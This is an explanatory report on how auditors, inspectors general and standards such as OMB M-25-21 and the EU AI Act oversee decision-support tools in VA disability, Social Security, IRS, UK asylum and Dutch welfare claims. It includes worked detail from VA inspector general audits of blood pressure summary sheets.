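# Oversight of AI Decision-Support Tools in Government Benefit and Asylum Decisions

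## How the tools enter a claim, and who checks them

Governments decide millions of claims a year for disability benefits, survivors' pensions, welfare payments and asylum. The officials who decide these claims are adjudicators, although agencies use other titles. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) calls most of its adjudicators "claims processors", and the UK Home Office calls its adjudicators "decision makers". Many adjudicators now use decision-support tools, which are programs that gather evidence, summarise it, warn of problems or recommend a result, while the official makes the decision.

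Agencies use these tools in large part because of the volume of work. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to Congress from the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that VA paid more than $195 billion in disability compensation to over 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) says that the Social Security Administration receives about 2.2 million disability claims a year and that one applicant's medical records can run past 1,000 pages.

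An official who works from a summary may never learn what it left out, so testing the software alone is not enough. Auditors and inspectors also have to judge whether officials had good reasons for accepting or overriding an output, and check whether staff who report mistakes are told the outcome. VA has the fullest public record on these questions.

### One claim, from application to appeal

A veteran who already receives VA compensation for high blood pressure might apply for a higher rating. The rating is a percentage, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, that sets the monthly payment.

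The application arrives on paper or through VA's website. Software turns the form into text, matches it to the veteran's record, identifies the conditions and opens a claim. *VBA Automation Helps Serve Veterans More Efficiently & Equitably* (Gatti, 2024) reports that VA opens more than 70 per cent of claims within 24 hours of receiving the mail. Gatti was then acting director of VA's automation office.

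When the software cannot process a form, an employee takes over, and mistakes can happen at this step too. *Barrett, VA Officials Discuss IT Modernization And Claim Processing* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Tom Barrett, transcribes an exchange about a veteran who listed 14 conditions on a form whose layout had shifted in a free online editor. The software passed the form to an employee, who entered only the first condition. Derek Herbert, a senior VA benefits official, replied that the automation had worked as intended and the employee had made the mistake. When asked where VA's error statistics would count the 13 missing conditions, Herbert could not say and promised to find out.

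Next, the software checks whether the claim is suitable for automated processing. Among other things, VA must not have already denied the veteran's claim for the same condition, and the veteran's service treatment records must be on file. Claims that fail this check go to staff. For the rest, the software searches medical and service records and lists what it finds on a summary sheet. In manual processing, a veterans service representative gathers this evidence, and a rating veterans service representative, or rater, decides the claim.

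A rules engine, which applies a fixed set of if-then tests, then compares the evidence with the criteria for the condition. The Veterans Benefits Administration (2022), the part of VA that handles claims, explains in a guide that the engine marks a claim "Ready for Decision" and sends it to a rater if the medical evidence is sufficient. If not, the system requests a medical examination. This step shapes the evidence the rater will see but does not settle entitlement. The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), a union that represents claims processors, objects in its *Statement for the Record* (2026) that automated screening of private medical records marks some claims ready when they are not and misidentifies the conditions veterans are claiming.

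The rater works in another program, the Veterans Benefits Management System for Rating, which calculates a suggested rating and a start date for payments. It also displays warnings, called flags, when something in the claim may be wrong, for instance when the rater is about to count the same symptoms under two diagnoses. Going past a flag or changing a calculated result is an override, and the software requires a justification for each one. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026), some flags require the rater to choose from a list and others require a typed explanation.

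VA then sends the veteran a letter with the decision and the evidence behind it. A veteran who disagrees can ask VA to review the decision or appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, and from there to a federal court. A VA official recently put the appeal rate at around 11 per cent, according to The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military. Social Security claims follow a similar course. An examiner at a state agency makes the initial decision, and an administrative law judge can hear the case on appeal.

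### Automated Decision Support, IMAGEN and the UK asylum tools

A program called Automated Decision Support writes VA's summary sheets. VA first piloted it in December 2021 at its Boise, Idaho office, only for veterans seeking a higher rating for high blood pressure, because the criteria for that condition are objective. The tool pulled blood pressure readings and medications from VA treatment records and, starting in January 2022, also from the veteran's electronic claims folder. Each sheet included a note that the search did not cover every source and that the rater had to check the others by hand, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023).

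VA expanded the tool quickly. By January 2023 it had added 56 diagnostic codes, the numbers it gives to medical conditions, and Gatti counted 171 in April 2024. In 2026 a former head of VA's automation work gave The War Horse a figure of more than 170, so the list seems to have grown little since 2024, though VA plans to expand it. The display has also changed. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* quotes Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, describing screens that show employees which requirements a claim has satisfied, which goes somewhat further than listing evidence. Devlin also estimated that VA updates the tool every six to eight weeks, so an audit lasting a year or more may describe a version that staff no longer use.

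Robert Orifici, a VA technology official, told Congress in July 2026 that a trained VA employee decides every disability claim, according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs; GAO Warns of Unintended Consequences*. His statement covers only disability claims. VA uses separate software to grant some survivors' claims with no employee involved.

Social Security's nearest equivalent is Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN), which helps examiners find relevant passages in medical records. GAO's *IT Investment Management* (2025) describes it as a platform that uses machine learning and predictive analytics, and the National Academy of Social Insurance reported in April 2025 that some state examiners used it. The agency has larger plans. In an inventory of its AI systems, the Social Security Administration (2024) calls IMAGEN a foundation for "machine-based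 decisional guidance". The inventory also lists Insight, a tool for hearings and appeals that analyses the text of decisions and alerts adjudicators to possible quality problems.

The UK Home Office has piloted two tools with asylum decision makers. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises the department's information about conditions in the applicant's country. Both use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but the official still decides the claim.

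### What the software does, and how

Errors take different forms depending on what the software does. A summary often leaves something out, and the official can discover the omission only by opening the file. A flag may appear when nothing is wrong, or fail to appear when something is, but an official who overrides a flag leaves a record that auditors can examine later. A calculated or recommended result gives the official a definite answer, which is easy to compare with the evidence but just as easy to accept without checking. Officials may then show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong.

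In end-to-end automation, software decides the claim and issues the notice with no official involved. VA began phasing it in for survivors' benefits in May 2020, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). The software extracts data from documents such as death certificates, applies preset rules, authorises payment and produces the letter. It cannot refuse a claim, and sends any it cannot grant to staff. *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025), also by the Inspector General, covers automation that produces decisions and letters for burial benefits.

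Tools that do the same job can use different technology. Fixed rules are instructions people write in advance, and anyone with access can trace how they led to a result. Machine learning finds patterns in past data and uses them to classify or predict. Generative models, a branch of machine learning, produce new text. Automated Decision Support does not fit neatly into any one of these categories. The VA inspectors described a "rules-based search engine" in 2023, while VA's 2025 inventory lists the tool as using machine learning. GovCIO Media & Research's *VBA Uses Automation to Tackle Claims Surge, Augment Workforce* quotes Becky Lindstrom, director of VA's benefits automation office, on a large language model inside a "rules-based process".

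| Tool | Job | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| VA Automated Decision Support | Summarises evidence; routes the claim or orders an examination | Mixed: rules, text recognition, machine learning |
| VA rating software | Warns; calculates a suggested result | Fixed rules |
| VA survivors' automation | Decides end to end, grants only | Fixed rules, applied to data from scanned documents |
| Social Security IMAGEN | Finds and organises medical evidence | Machine learning |
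| Social Security Insight | Warns of weaknesses in decisions | Language processing and other AI techniques |
| UK asylum tools | Summarise interviews and country information | Generative models |

Several of the most detailed audits concern the rule-based tools, but most of the tests they use do not depend on the technology. If a language model had produced the output, an auditor would still compare a summary with the file, or ask whether a rater had good grounds for an override, in the same way.

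Error diagnosis carries over less well from rule-based tools to generative models. A faulty rule gives the same wrong result on the same facts until somebody rewrites it. In *PACT Act Implementation*, testimony for the Veterans of Foreign Wars, Orto warned that automated errors could spread across thousands of claims before anyone corrected them. But an auditor can read the rule and test the repair. A generative model may handle nine files well and get the tenth wrong, and Thomas cautioned that even the designers of such systems may not fully understand how they generate outputs. Audits of rule-based tools therefore probably understate how hard it will be to find the cause of an error in a generative model.

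### Who checks

Agencies do most of the checking themselves. In quality review, an agency's own specialists re-examine a sample of its decisions; at VA they check three to five random claims from each rater every month. The War Horse reported in 2026 that accuracy in these reviews was about 94 per cent for individual medical issues, against a target of 98, and 84 per cent for whole claims. The second figure is lower because one wrong issue makes the whole claim wrong. Because VA samples by employee, the reviews work for supervising raters but not for testing a tool. A VA quality official told the inspectors in 2023 that the procedures did not capture results for individual disabilities, so reviewers could easily miss a fault in the summaries for one condition. Social Security also uses software in the oversight itself, with machine learning choosing which disability decisions its reviewers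 will check.

An inspector general is an independent office within a US agency that audits the agency and reports to its head and to Congress. VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) samples claims, reviews the evidence and determines what each decision should have been. It can recommend changes but cannot order them.

National audit offices work for the legislature, GAO for Congress and the National Audit Office for the UK Parliament. They often start with an agency's paperwork. For its 2025 review of Social Security's technology spending, GAO picked IMAGEN as one of three projects and checked whether the agency had the performance documents its own procedures require and whether they were complete. Inspectorates look more directly at daily work. The UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examines how the Home Office handles asylum cases, partly by sampling files and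 interviewing staff.

Appeal bodies and courts review only the cases that claimants bring. Derek Debus, a lawyer for veterans, told The War Horse that successful appeals and returned cases are a better measure of error than VA's quality reviews, which Debus compared to police officers investigating themselves. The point about independence is fair, but appeals are a skewed sample because a veteran who receives too much has no reason to appeal and some who receive too little give up.

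### The parts of an audit finding

Auditors usually build a finding from a criterion, a condition, a cause and an effect, and attach a recommendation. The OIG's 2026 review of overrides is an example of this structure.

The criterion is the law, rule or standard that the auditor compares the agency's actions with. Here it included the regulations that limit repeat medical examinations and forbid rating the same disability twice. The condition is what the auditor found, in this case about 9,900 overrides in six months that either lacked good grounds or lacked a valid justification. The OIG said the cause was a lack of guidance on justifications and of regular reviews. The effect was unnecessary examinations and improper payments, meaning payments that VA should not have made, that were the wrong amount or that went to the wrong person. The OIG recommended, among other things, that VA write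 the guidance and bring back the reviews.

The evidence is firmer for some of these parts than for others. The auditors found the condition by re-examining a sample of 244 overrides, and VA agreed with the results. They inferred the cause from manuals and interviews. The inference is plausible, but VA had not changed its policy by December 2025, so the auditors could not measure whether guidance would reduce the number.

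### Error reports and feedback to staff

Officials tend to use "feedback" for both the error reports staff send to the office that runs a tool and the information staff get back. For example, a rater might notice that a summary sheet lists an oxygen level as a blood pressure reading, a mistake the OIG found in the Boise pilot. The rater reports the error to the office, which may correct the search. Feedback to staff covers whether the office accepted the report and what it did, or, after an override, whether the rater was right.

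Information can flow up to a tool's owners without flowing back down to the staff who use it, and vice versa. Lindstrom described a "feedback loop" in which claims processors' comments had reshaped VA's tools, but this leaves open whether the people who commented got an answer. In quality review, a reviewer can tell a rater that a decision was wrong, while the tool's owners never learn that a bad summary led to it.

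Overrides ought to inform both the rating software and the feedback raters get. VA designed the override process partly to improve the software, and its quality teams were responsible for reviewing overrides until VA removed that duty in July 2020. A rater who wrongly dismisses a flag and gets no feedback has little reason to treat the next one differently.

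## The standards auditors apply, and audits of documents and controls

An auditor who finds that raters get no feedback on their overrides can report this as a failing only if a law, standard or policy required the agency to provide it. GAO's framework for AI, a US statute on VA claims, two White House memoranda, the EU AI Act and a British government handbook now bear on decision-support tools in benefit and asylum work. They differ in how binding and detailed they are, but none requires an agency to answer an employee who reports an error.

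### GAO's framework and the PACT Act

GAO published its AI Accountability Framework in 2021 for agencies that use AI and for the auditors who examine them. Thomas described the framework's four principles to Congress in July 2026. Governance means that an agency establishes processes to manage, operate and oversee a system. The data principle means that the agency makes sure its data sources and processing are reliable and representative. Performance means that results are consistent with the programme's objectives, and monitoring means checking that the system stays reliable and relevant over time.

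Each principle includes more detailed practices. GAO expects agencies to write procedures for human supervision, plan routine monitoring, decide how far a system's data or behaviour may drift before somebody steps in, and record what they found and corrected. For a VA summary sheet, an auditor applying the performance principle would ask whether the sheet lists the evidence a rater needs. Under the monitoring principle, the auditor would ask whether it still does after one of the tool's frequent updates. The framework sets no appeal procedure for claimants and no rule about responding to staff. It is voluntary, so an agency that departs from it breaks no law. GAO is now updating it.

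Thomas called it vital to keep a "human in the loop" and borrowed a definition from Singapore's model framework for AI governance, under which the person keeps full control, the AI only recommends or supplies input, and the person makes the final decision. VA's disability claims process formally meets that definition. But a rater who approves a claim from the summary sheet without opening the file also meets it, so an auditor can learn little from it about how much the rater checked.

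Thomas told Congress that section 701(b) of the PACT Act of 2022 required VA to plan how to modernise its benefits systems to make decisions faster and more accurate, and called for automated decision support. Under the Act's principles for the plan, employees should continue to decide claims, and automation should not handle claims from start to finish or weaken claimants' rights to due process.

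Principles for a plan are harder to audit against than a prohibition would be. The section sets no schedule for checking a tool after release and provides no channel for staff to report errors. Speed and accuracy are both usable criteria, but VA can measure speed with data from its computer systems, whereas to measure accuracy, someone must decide a sample of claims again.

### The White House rules for high-impact AI

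The most specific US criteria are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace it and its Biden-era predecessor to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. Both memoranda set minimum practices for managing risk, so the basic approach has survived a change of administration.

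The practices apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights or access to government services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for deciding claims for critical benefits, determining whether people remain eligible, or assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who seek asylum. A tool can be high-impact even if an official is in charge of the decision.

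Before releasing a high-impact tool, the agency must test it in a way that reflects real use and complete an impact assessment. If the vendor will not share its code, the agency can still test the tool by querying it and studying the outputs. The assessment must cover, among other things, whether the data suit the tool's purpose. An agency employee who took no part in developing the tool must review the assessment, and an official then signs to accept the risk.

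After release, the agency must keep testing the tool and have people periodically review how it is working, where feasible, to notice changes in the software, the data or the setting. It must train the tool's operators to interpret its output. It must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", but OMB lets the agency decide what is suitable. People affected by an AI-enabled decision must be able to get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. An agency may use its existing appeals process, so the rule probably adds little for VA and Social Security claimants.

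Under OMB's feedback requirement, agencies must, where appropriate, give end users, including staff, and the public a way to comment on a use of AI, and they must consider the comments in decisions about it. An inbox that somebody reads would seem to be enough, since OMB does not require agencies to log each report, investigate it or tell the sender what happened.

Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they follow the practices. They must safely stop using any high-impact function that does not comply.

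Several exceptions narrow the rules, and the one for tools that are not a "principal basis" for a decision matters most for evidence summaries. An agency may conclude that a tool in one of the presumed categories does not meet the definition. The responsible official must put that conclusion in writing and notify the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. The VA could argue that it based a decision on the claims file and used the summary sheet only as an aid. The federal personnel office has already taken a similar position on hiring, which is also on OMB's list. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reported the office's view that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category.

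OMB also excludes systems that run entirely on rules people have defined. The memorandum therefore appears not to cover VA's rating software, even though the OIG found thousands of faulty overrides there. Automated Decision Support is probably covered, since VA lists it as using machine learning. VA's survivors' automation is harder to classify because it applies fixed rules to data that other software has extracted from scanned documents.

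Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, although the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. The mistakes the OIG found in VA's Boise pilot suggest that pilots can be worth auditing. The chief AI officer may also waive a practice that would raise risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. A waiver requires a written risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days, yearly certification and a public summary. An auditor can check these documents quickly, but needs to know the tool to judge whether the waiver was wise.

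A narrower memorandum, M-26-04, does cover reports from staff. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies to update their procurement policies by March 2026 so that employees who use large language models can report outputs that breach two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking includes answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A summary that invented a blood pressure reading would fairly clearly breach this principle, but it is less clear whether one that left out a hospital stay would.

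The vendor must also provide a way to receive feedback, but a general inbox is enough and the vendor does not have to reply. The memorandum covers models that agencies buy. For models they build themselves, agencies weigh a list of factors before deciding whether to apply it. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### The EU AI Act and the UK AI Playbook

The EU AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to decide who gets essential benefits or to help examine asylum applications, including the reliability of the evidence. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the public authorities using the systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority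 for the job, monitor the systems in use, and tell suppliers about risks and serious incidents. Suppliers must also monitor their systems after release.

A person affected by a decision can ask the authority to explain the system's role in it, and can complain to a regulator. The Act does not give an employee who reports an error the right to an answer.

The Act has an exception much like OMB's. A system that only does preparatory work, or does not materially influence the decision, can be left out of the high-risk category if its supplier documents why. Suppliers of summarising tools have an incentive to claim this exception.

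Dates also limit the Act's use as an audit criterion, because an auditor who faults an agency under it must first show that the duty already applied. As passed, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. Authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless a significant design change makes the duties apply sooner.

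In the UK, the Government Digital Service published the AI Playbook in February 2025 as guidance for departments. It creates no legal duties and gives claimants no new right of appeal. Its ten principles include keeping meaningful human control at the right stages and managing a tool throughout its life, with monitoring after release. Under the Playbook, departments should have people validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced, and should let users report bad content for a person to review. The Playbook has come up in the dispute over the Home Office's asylum tools.

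| Standard | Force | Way for staff to report errors | Must staff get a reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO framework | Voluntary | None specified | No |
| PACT Act, section 701(b) | Statute, with principles for a plan | None specified | No |
| M-25-21 | Binding for high-impact AI | Option to submit feedback | No |
| M-26-04 | Binding for language models that agencies buy | Process for reporting breaches of two principles | No |
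| EU AI Act | Law, with a phased start | None specified; the authority informs the supplier of risks | No |
| UK AI Playbook | Guidance | Recommended | No |

An auditor can still criticise an agency for not answering staff questions. But the criterion would have to come from the agency's own policy or from general internal control standards, under which managers should give staff the information they need for their work.

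### What documents can establish

Auditors use the word "control" for any step an agency takes to prevent or catch mistakes, such as a monthly accuracy report or a second reader for difficult decisions. A document audit checks whether the control exists in writing and whether records show that staff carried it out. These audits are fairly quick and can cover many systems at once, and agencies usually find the results hard to dispute. However, the documents seldom show whether the control catches errors.

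Suppose an agency's rules require a monthly check of 100 AI summaries, and its files hold twelve reports showing no errors. From these files, the auditor can tell that someone produced the reports, but not whether the summaries were accurate. The reviewers may have read each summary for sense without opening the medical file, in which case they could not have noticed an omission. To find out, the auditor would have to read the original evidence for some of the same claims.

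### Social Security: measures without follow-through

GAO's 2025 review of Social Security technology is a document audit of this kind. GAO checked whether the medical evidence tool IMAGEN and two other disability projects each had documented performance measures, an estimate of the return on investment, and a regular record of what the project delivered.

The agency recorded monthly figures for six of IMAGEN's eight performance measures in 2022, four in 2023 and two in 2024. It never estimated the return on investment. Officials told GAO that project teams can find it hard to choose useful measures early. That does not explain IMAGEN's record very well, since its team had chosen measures and then stopped tracking most of them.

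Several of the measures counted users or how often employees used the tool's features. These figures are hard to interpret because examiners will use a tool heavily if it helps them or if they trust it too much. Another measure compared processing times for cases with and without IMAGEN, but the agency tracked it for only about a year. Even a complete series would have needed careful interpretation, because examiners may have used IMAGEN for particular kinds of cases, and a decision can be faster because the examiner missed something. GAO did not re-examine any disability decisions, so its review does not show whether IMAGEN made them better or worse.

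The other two projects did no better overall. The agency had none of the three kinds of document for enhancements to the national system that processes disability cases. The system for hearings and appeals had 14 measures, and the agency tracked five of them monthly in 2024. GAO picked the projects for their funding and importance, and cautioned against generalising from them to the rest of the agency's technology.

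A review board of senior executives was supposed to oversee projects like these. GAO read its minutes for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and found that members mostly discussed the next year's funding. Officials said that the board could not regularly review the performance of about 40 projects, and that the executives in charge of each area briefed senior leaders about twice a year. In December 2024, officials added that project teams were encouraged, but not required, to track the value they delivered, although the written procedures called for it. A board working this way would probably not have noticed that fewer and fewer figures were coming in on IMAGEN.

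GAO also found that the agency had no process for the board to oversee systems in operation. Those systems accounted for about $2 billion, or 90 per cent, of the technology budget in fiscal year 2024. This gap matters for decision-support tools because medical records, rules and working habits keep changing after the developers have finished. The agency agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations.

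The Social Security Administration's own inspector general asked more directly about accuracy. In a 2025 audit of a contract with Johns Hopkins for work on the disability programmes, the inspector general's office recommended that the agency set metrics to show whether the products it had put to use were improving the programmes' efficiency and accuracy. The office also recommended that the agency plan when and how to use the remaining analyses, prototypes and recommendations, and how to track whether they helped.

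The first recommendation is harder to satisfy than anything GAO asked about IMAGEN because it covers accuracy. An agency can count users automatically, but testing accuracy usually requires experienced examiners to decide cases again without seeing the first result. The Social Security Administration OIG had not closed either recommendation as of June 2026, but that does not show that the products were failing.

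### The tax agency: checks without records

In a September 2026 report, the inspector general for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, examined five of the agency's uses of AI. One had documents describing the procedures staff used in testing, and the other four had no testing documentation (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*).

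Programme managers and data scientists told the inspectors that staff had been checking data quality, so the four systems out of five without documented checks were not necessarily untested. The unit in charge had not made it a priority to document or standardise the checks. Its managers conceded that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk. Even if every check was sound, without a record nobody can repeat it after an update or see which data it covered. Five uses are also too few to describe the whole agency, which has hundreds, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026).

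An auditor who had read only the IRS's written policy would have formed too favourable a picture, because some impact assessments were still missing in September 2026, five months after OMB's deadline. The policy calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses and for processes to monitor how well they perform. It also assigns an official to review, and if necessary override, any decision that a presumed high-impact use is not one. According to Bracken, the agency undertook to complete the missing assessments by November 2026 for high-impact uses already deployed.

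A document audit can also miss a tool. Auditors often choose what to examine from the agency's AI inventory, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the IRS inventory left out some of the agency's uses of AI. Staff cuts had also left the IRS short of people with the skills to support or develop the tools. Thomas reported that VA, by contrast, had carried out a 2023 recommendation to fix its inventory, and that the number of entries rose from 40 in 2023 to 367 in December 2025. Some of that rise may come from fuller reporting rather than new AI.

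### The Dutch audits and the Avola register

The Netherlands Court of Audit was among the early auditors of government algorithms. In 2022 it examined nine of them against a framework covering governance, data and models, privacy, IT security and ethics. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six did not, for example because the agency had too little control over how the algorithm performed or had not checked it for bias. A pass meant that the agency had the expected safeguards, but it did not show that the algorithm's results were right.

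The Court followed this in 2024 with a survey of AI across central government, in which seventy organisations reported 433 systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and had entered only about 5 per cent in the national algorithm register, where government bodies publicly describe the algorithms they use.

Registers are meant to let outsiders do some of the checking. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tested how far one Dutch city's register allows this, using its entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide whether people qualify for welfare. Avola applies the written law as business rules that legal experts have validated. The entry describes the data Avola uses, the legal articles behind it and the complaints procedure, and stresses that the caseworker has the final say.

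The researchers worked with eight people: four city employees, two staff from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations. Six of them took part in workshops where they marked up a map of the system, adding what the register had left out. The researchers then used the maps in system-theoretic process analysis, a method from industrial safety. The analyst names the losses to prevent, such as wrongly denying someone benefits, and maps who controls what and who reports to whom. The analyst then looks for actions that could be unsafe and works out how they might combine with other faults to cause those losses.

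In one scenario, Avola draws on out-of-date information about an applicant and recommends a refusal. The caseworker is supposed to catch this. But a legal adviser from one of the civil society organisations pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and they may have to write a justification for quality staff to examine if they disagree with Avola, while agreeing requires no explanation. The register entry would be the same whether caseworkers felt free to disagree or had almost stopped doing so.

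Similarly, VA raters must justify overriding a flag but not following it. There are good reasons to require justifications, and auditors depend on them. But the requirement makes agreeing with the flag the easier choice, and a written statement that the official decides does not reveal this.

No caseworkers or Avola developers took part in the study, so de Troya and colleagues can show that the register lacks this information, but not that Avola's users feel pressured to agree. The refusal based on old data is a hypothetical case.

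Their findings on the city's documents are firmer, because the city let them read its internal assessment of fundamental rights. The register records only that the city had carried out this assessment and one of data protection, with a "Yes" for each. The researchers found no evidence of violations in the assessment, but they did find that the city was not tracking error metrics. When asked which metrics it used, the city had answered that errors happen but are too marginal to quantify. Without counting errors, the city had little basis for calling them marginal. The assessment also mentioned "legal tests" before release without explaining what they involved. The supplier may well test Avola more rigorously, but the assessment did not record any such testing.

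An auditor who checked only that the assessment existed would have passed it. Reading the answers was enough to expose the gap, so document audits can go further than they often do. But a document audit could not have established how many of Avola's recommendations were wrong.

The study found similar uncertainty about error reports. Incident reports about Avola go to the supplier, but one participant could not tell whether these were technical logs or caseworkers' accounts of wrong results in individual cases, or what anyone did in response. Complaints from the public go to the caseworker handling the case. De Troya and colleagues warn that the city may therefore be settling complaints one at a time without looking for a common fault in the software.

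Registers can still be useful. Earlier research cited in the study found that having to fill one in pushes organisations to take stock of their algorithms and the risks. Ombudsmen, journalists and researchers can also use an entry as a starting point for requesting the documents behind it. But to learn whether caseworkers are free to disagree with Avola, an auditor would have to count how often they do, compare their justifications with the case files, and talk to them.

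## Deciding the claims again: two audits of VA tools

Someone has to decide a sample of finished claims again to find out how often claims go wrong when software helps to decide them. VA's inspector general has done this for two tools. An audit published in September 2023 covered the summary sheets in VA's pilot on high blood pressure. Another, published in April 2026, covered survivors' benefits that software had granted with no employee involved.

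### How auditors re-examine claims

The auditors list every claim of one kind that went through the tool in a set period and draw a random sample. For each claim, they read the evidence in the file and work out what VA should have decided under the law and its own manual. Where VA did something else, they record an error and classify it, because a payment to the wrong person matters more than a missing date in a letter. They also show the errors to VA's quality specialists, who can argue that the original decision was right.

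Finally, auditors project the sample result to the whole list. If 5 of 100 sampled claims are wrong and the list has 10,000 claims, the best estimate is 500 wrong claims. A different random sample would give a somewhat different estimate, so statisticians add a confidence interval. The method for calculating a 95 per cent interval would capture the true figure in about 95 of every 100 samples. Small samples give wide intervals, and halving the width takes roughly four times as many claims. Because someone has to read each file, auditors often accept a wide interval.

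### The blood pressure summaries

VA's pilot had spread from Boise to four offices by August 2022, but it had handled only 183 claims by the end of September. The VA Office of Inspector General sampled 30 of the 97 claims that raters completed by May and 30 of the 86 they completed from June onwards. It used the later sample to see whether the early problems had persisted.

Eleven of the 30 summary sheets in the early sample were deficient, as were 17 of the 30 in the later one. Some left out blood pressure readings or medications. Others gave wrong readings or dates, or did not show that a reading came from an emergency room visit, when blood pressure may be unusually high. One sheet listed several oxygen levels as blood pressure readings, along with a reading dated 1 January 1902 for a veteran born in 1959.

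A rater would probably notice a reading from 1902, but an omission is harder to catch. VA rates high blood pressure on the "predominant" reading, meaning the most common or prevailing one. For another claim in the sample, the sheet listed two readings from a VA medical centre, one of them high enough for a bigger payment. It omitted a third reading from the same day, which was in the treatment records and was not high enough. The rater appears to have relied on the two readings on the sheet and granted the increase, although only one of the three readings supported it.

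The missing reading does not fully explain the mistake, because one high reading out of two is not obviously predominant either. Still, this is the audit's clearest example of an omission from a summary carrying over into a decision. Raters told the OIG that having to verify the sheets against the file made the sheets less helpful than expected. They also saw a risk that colleagues would use only the sheet, despite its printed note to check other sources.

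Raters had wrongly decided 8 of the 30 claims in each of the two samples. Some veterans received ratings that the evidence did not support, and others were wrongly refused an increase.

### Errors in the sheets and errors in the guidance

The sheets and the decisions went wrong for largely different reasons. The OIG attributed the deficient sheets to technical problems. The software missed, duplicated or misidentified some evidence, and it could not search the viewer that staff use for records from the Department of Defense and private doctors. The wrong decisions came mainly from the guidance given to raters.

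In December 2021 a leader of VA's automation office emailed the quality manager in Boise to say that one blood pressure reading was enough to decide a claim if it was consistent with the other evidence and there was no sign that the veteran was in distress at the time. VA's manual calls for three readings when a veteran is examined for a higher rating. In February 2022, at the automation office's request, VA also changed the manual to let raters skip the examination if the evidence was "otherwise adequate for rating purposes", but did not define "adequate".

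Raters in the pilot said they would decide automated and ordinary claims differently. VA's quality reviewers were also inconsistent. A national reviewer marked one decision as an error because it relied on a single reading, while a local reviewer accepted another decision that did the same.

One veteran in the sample had only one reading on file for the year before the claim. The rater left the rating unchanged without ordering an examination, which the OIG considered a premature denial. A perfect summary sheet would have listed the same single reading, so better software would not have prevented the error.

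Whether deciding a claim on one reading was an error depends on the audit criterion. VA's lawyers advised in December 2022 that the law does not forbid it, citing a court ruling. The Compensation Service, which sets VA's policy on disability claims, then obtained a medical opinion that one reading was not enough. In January 2023 the offices involved agreed to require three. At VA's request, the OIG changed its description of the single reading from "not sufficient" to "not sufficient under VA policy". VA's national reviewers later checked 35 automated claims that raters had decided on one reading and found that 27 needed correction.

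The OIG did not publish a count of the 16 wrong decisions by cause, or say how many came from claims with deficient sheets. The second figure would have helped to show whether bad sheets mislead raters. Since there were 28 deficient sheets and 16 wrong decisions, raters must have decided at least 12 claims correctly despite a deficient sheet. They may have checked the file, or the fault may have made no difference to the rating.

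News coverage tended to merge the two kinds of error. The full headline of *VA’s Automated Benefits System Made Errors*, an article from the Military Officers Association of America, attributed errors in 27 per cent of claims to the system. But that figure is the share of claims that people decided wrongly, mostly because of unclear guidance. The software's own failure rate, measured by deficient sheets, was 47 per cent. In the same article, Larry Reinkemeyer, the OIG official in charge of audits, described the system's faults as technical and largely fixable.

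### How much 60 claims can show

The auditors found 16 wrong decisions out of 60, or 27 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 17 to 39 per cent. For the 183 claims in the pilot alone, the interval narrows to about 19 to 37 per cent, because the auditors read a third of them. Even an error rate at the bottom of either range would be a poor result for a condition that VA chose because its criteria were objective.

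The rise in deficient sheets, from 11 to 17 out of 30, is weak evidence that quality declined. If quality had stayed the same, two samples of 30 would still differ by at least this much about one time in five. The 95 per cent interval for the change in the deficient share runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of more than 40. But a large improvement looks unlikely. The automation office's leaders had told the auditors about changes to the search software and then encouraged them to look at more claims.

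The audit's main problem was that the auditors did not re-examine any claims decided without the tool, so nobody can tell from their figures whether 27 per cent was worse than usual. A larger sample would not have solved this. The OIG also finds many errors in audits that are not about tools. In a review of decisions about painful scars, it counted 17,900 cases with at least one error in a year (Barrett, 2026, *Errors in disability cases for 'painful scars' resulted in overpayment*, Military Times).

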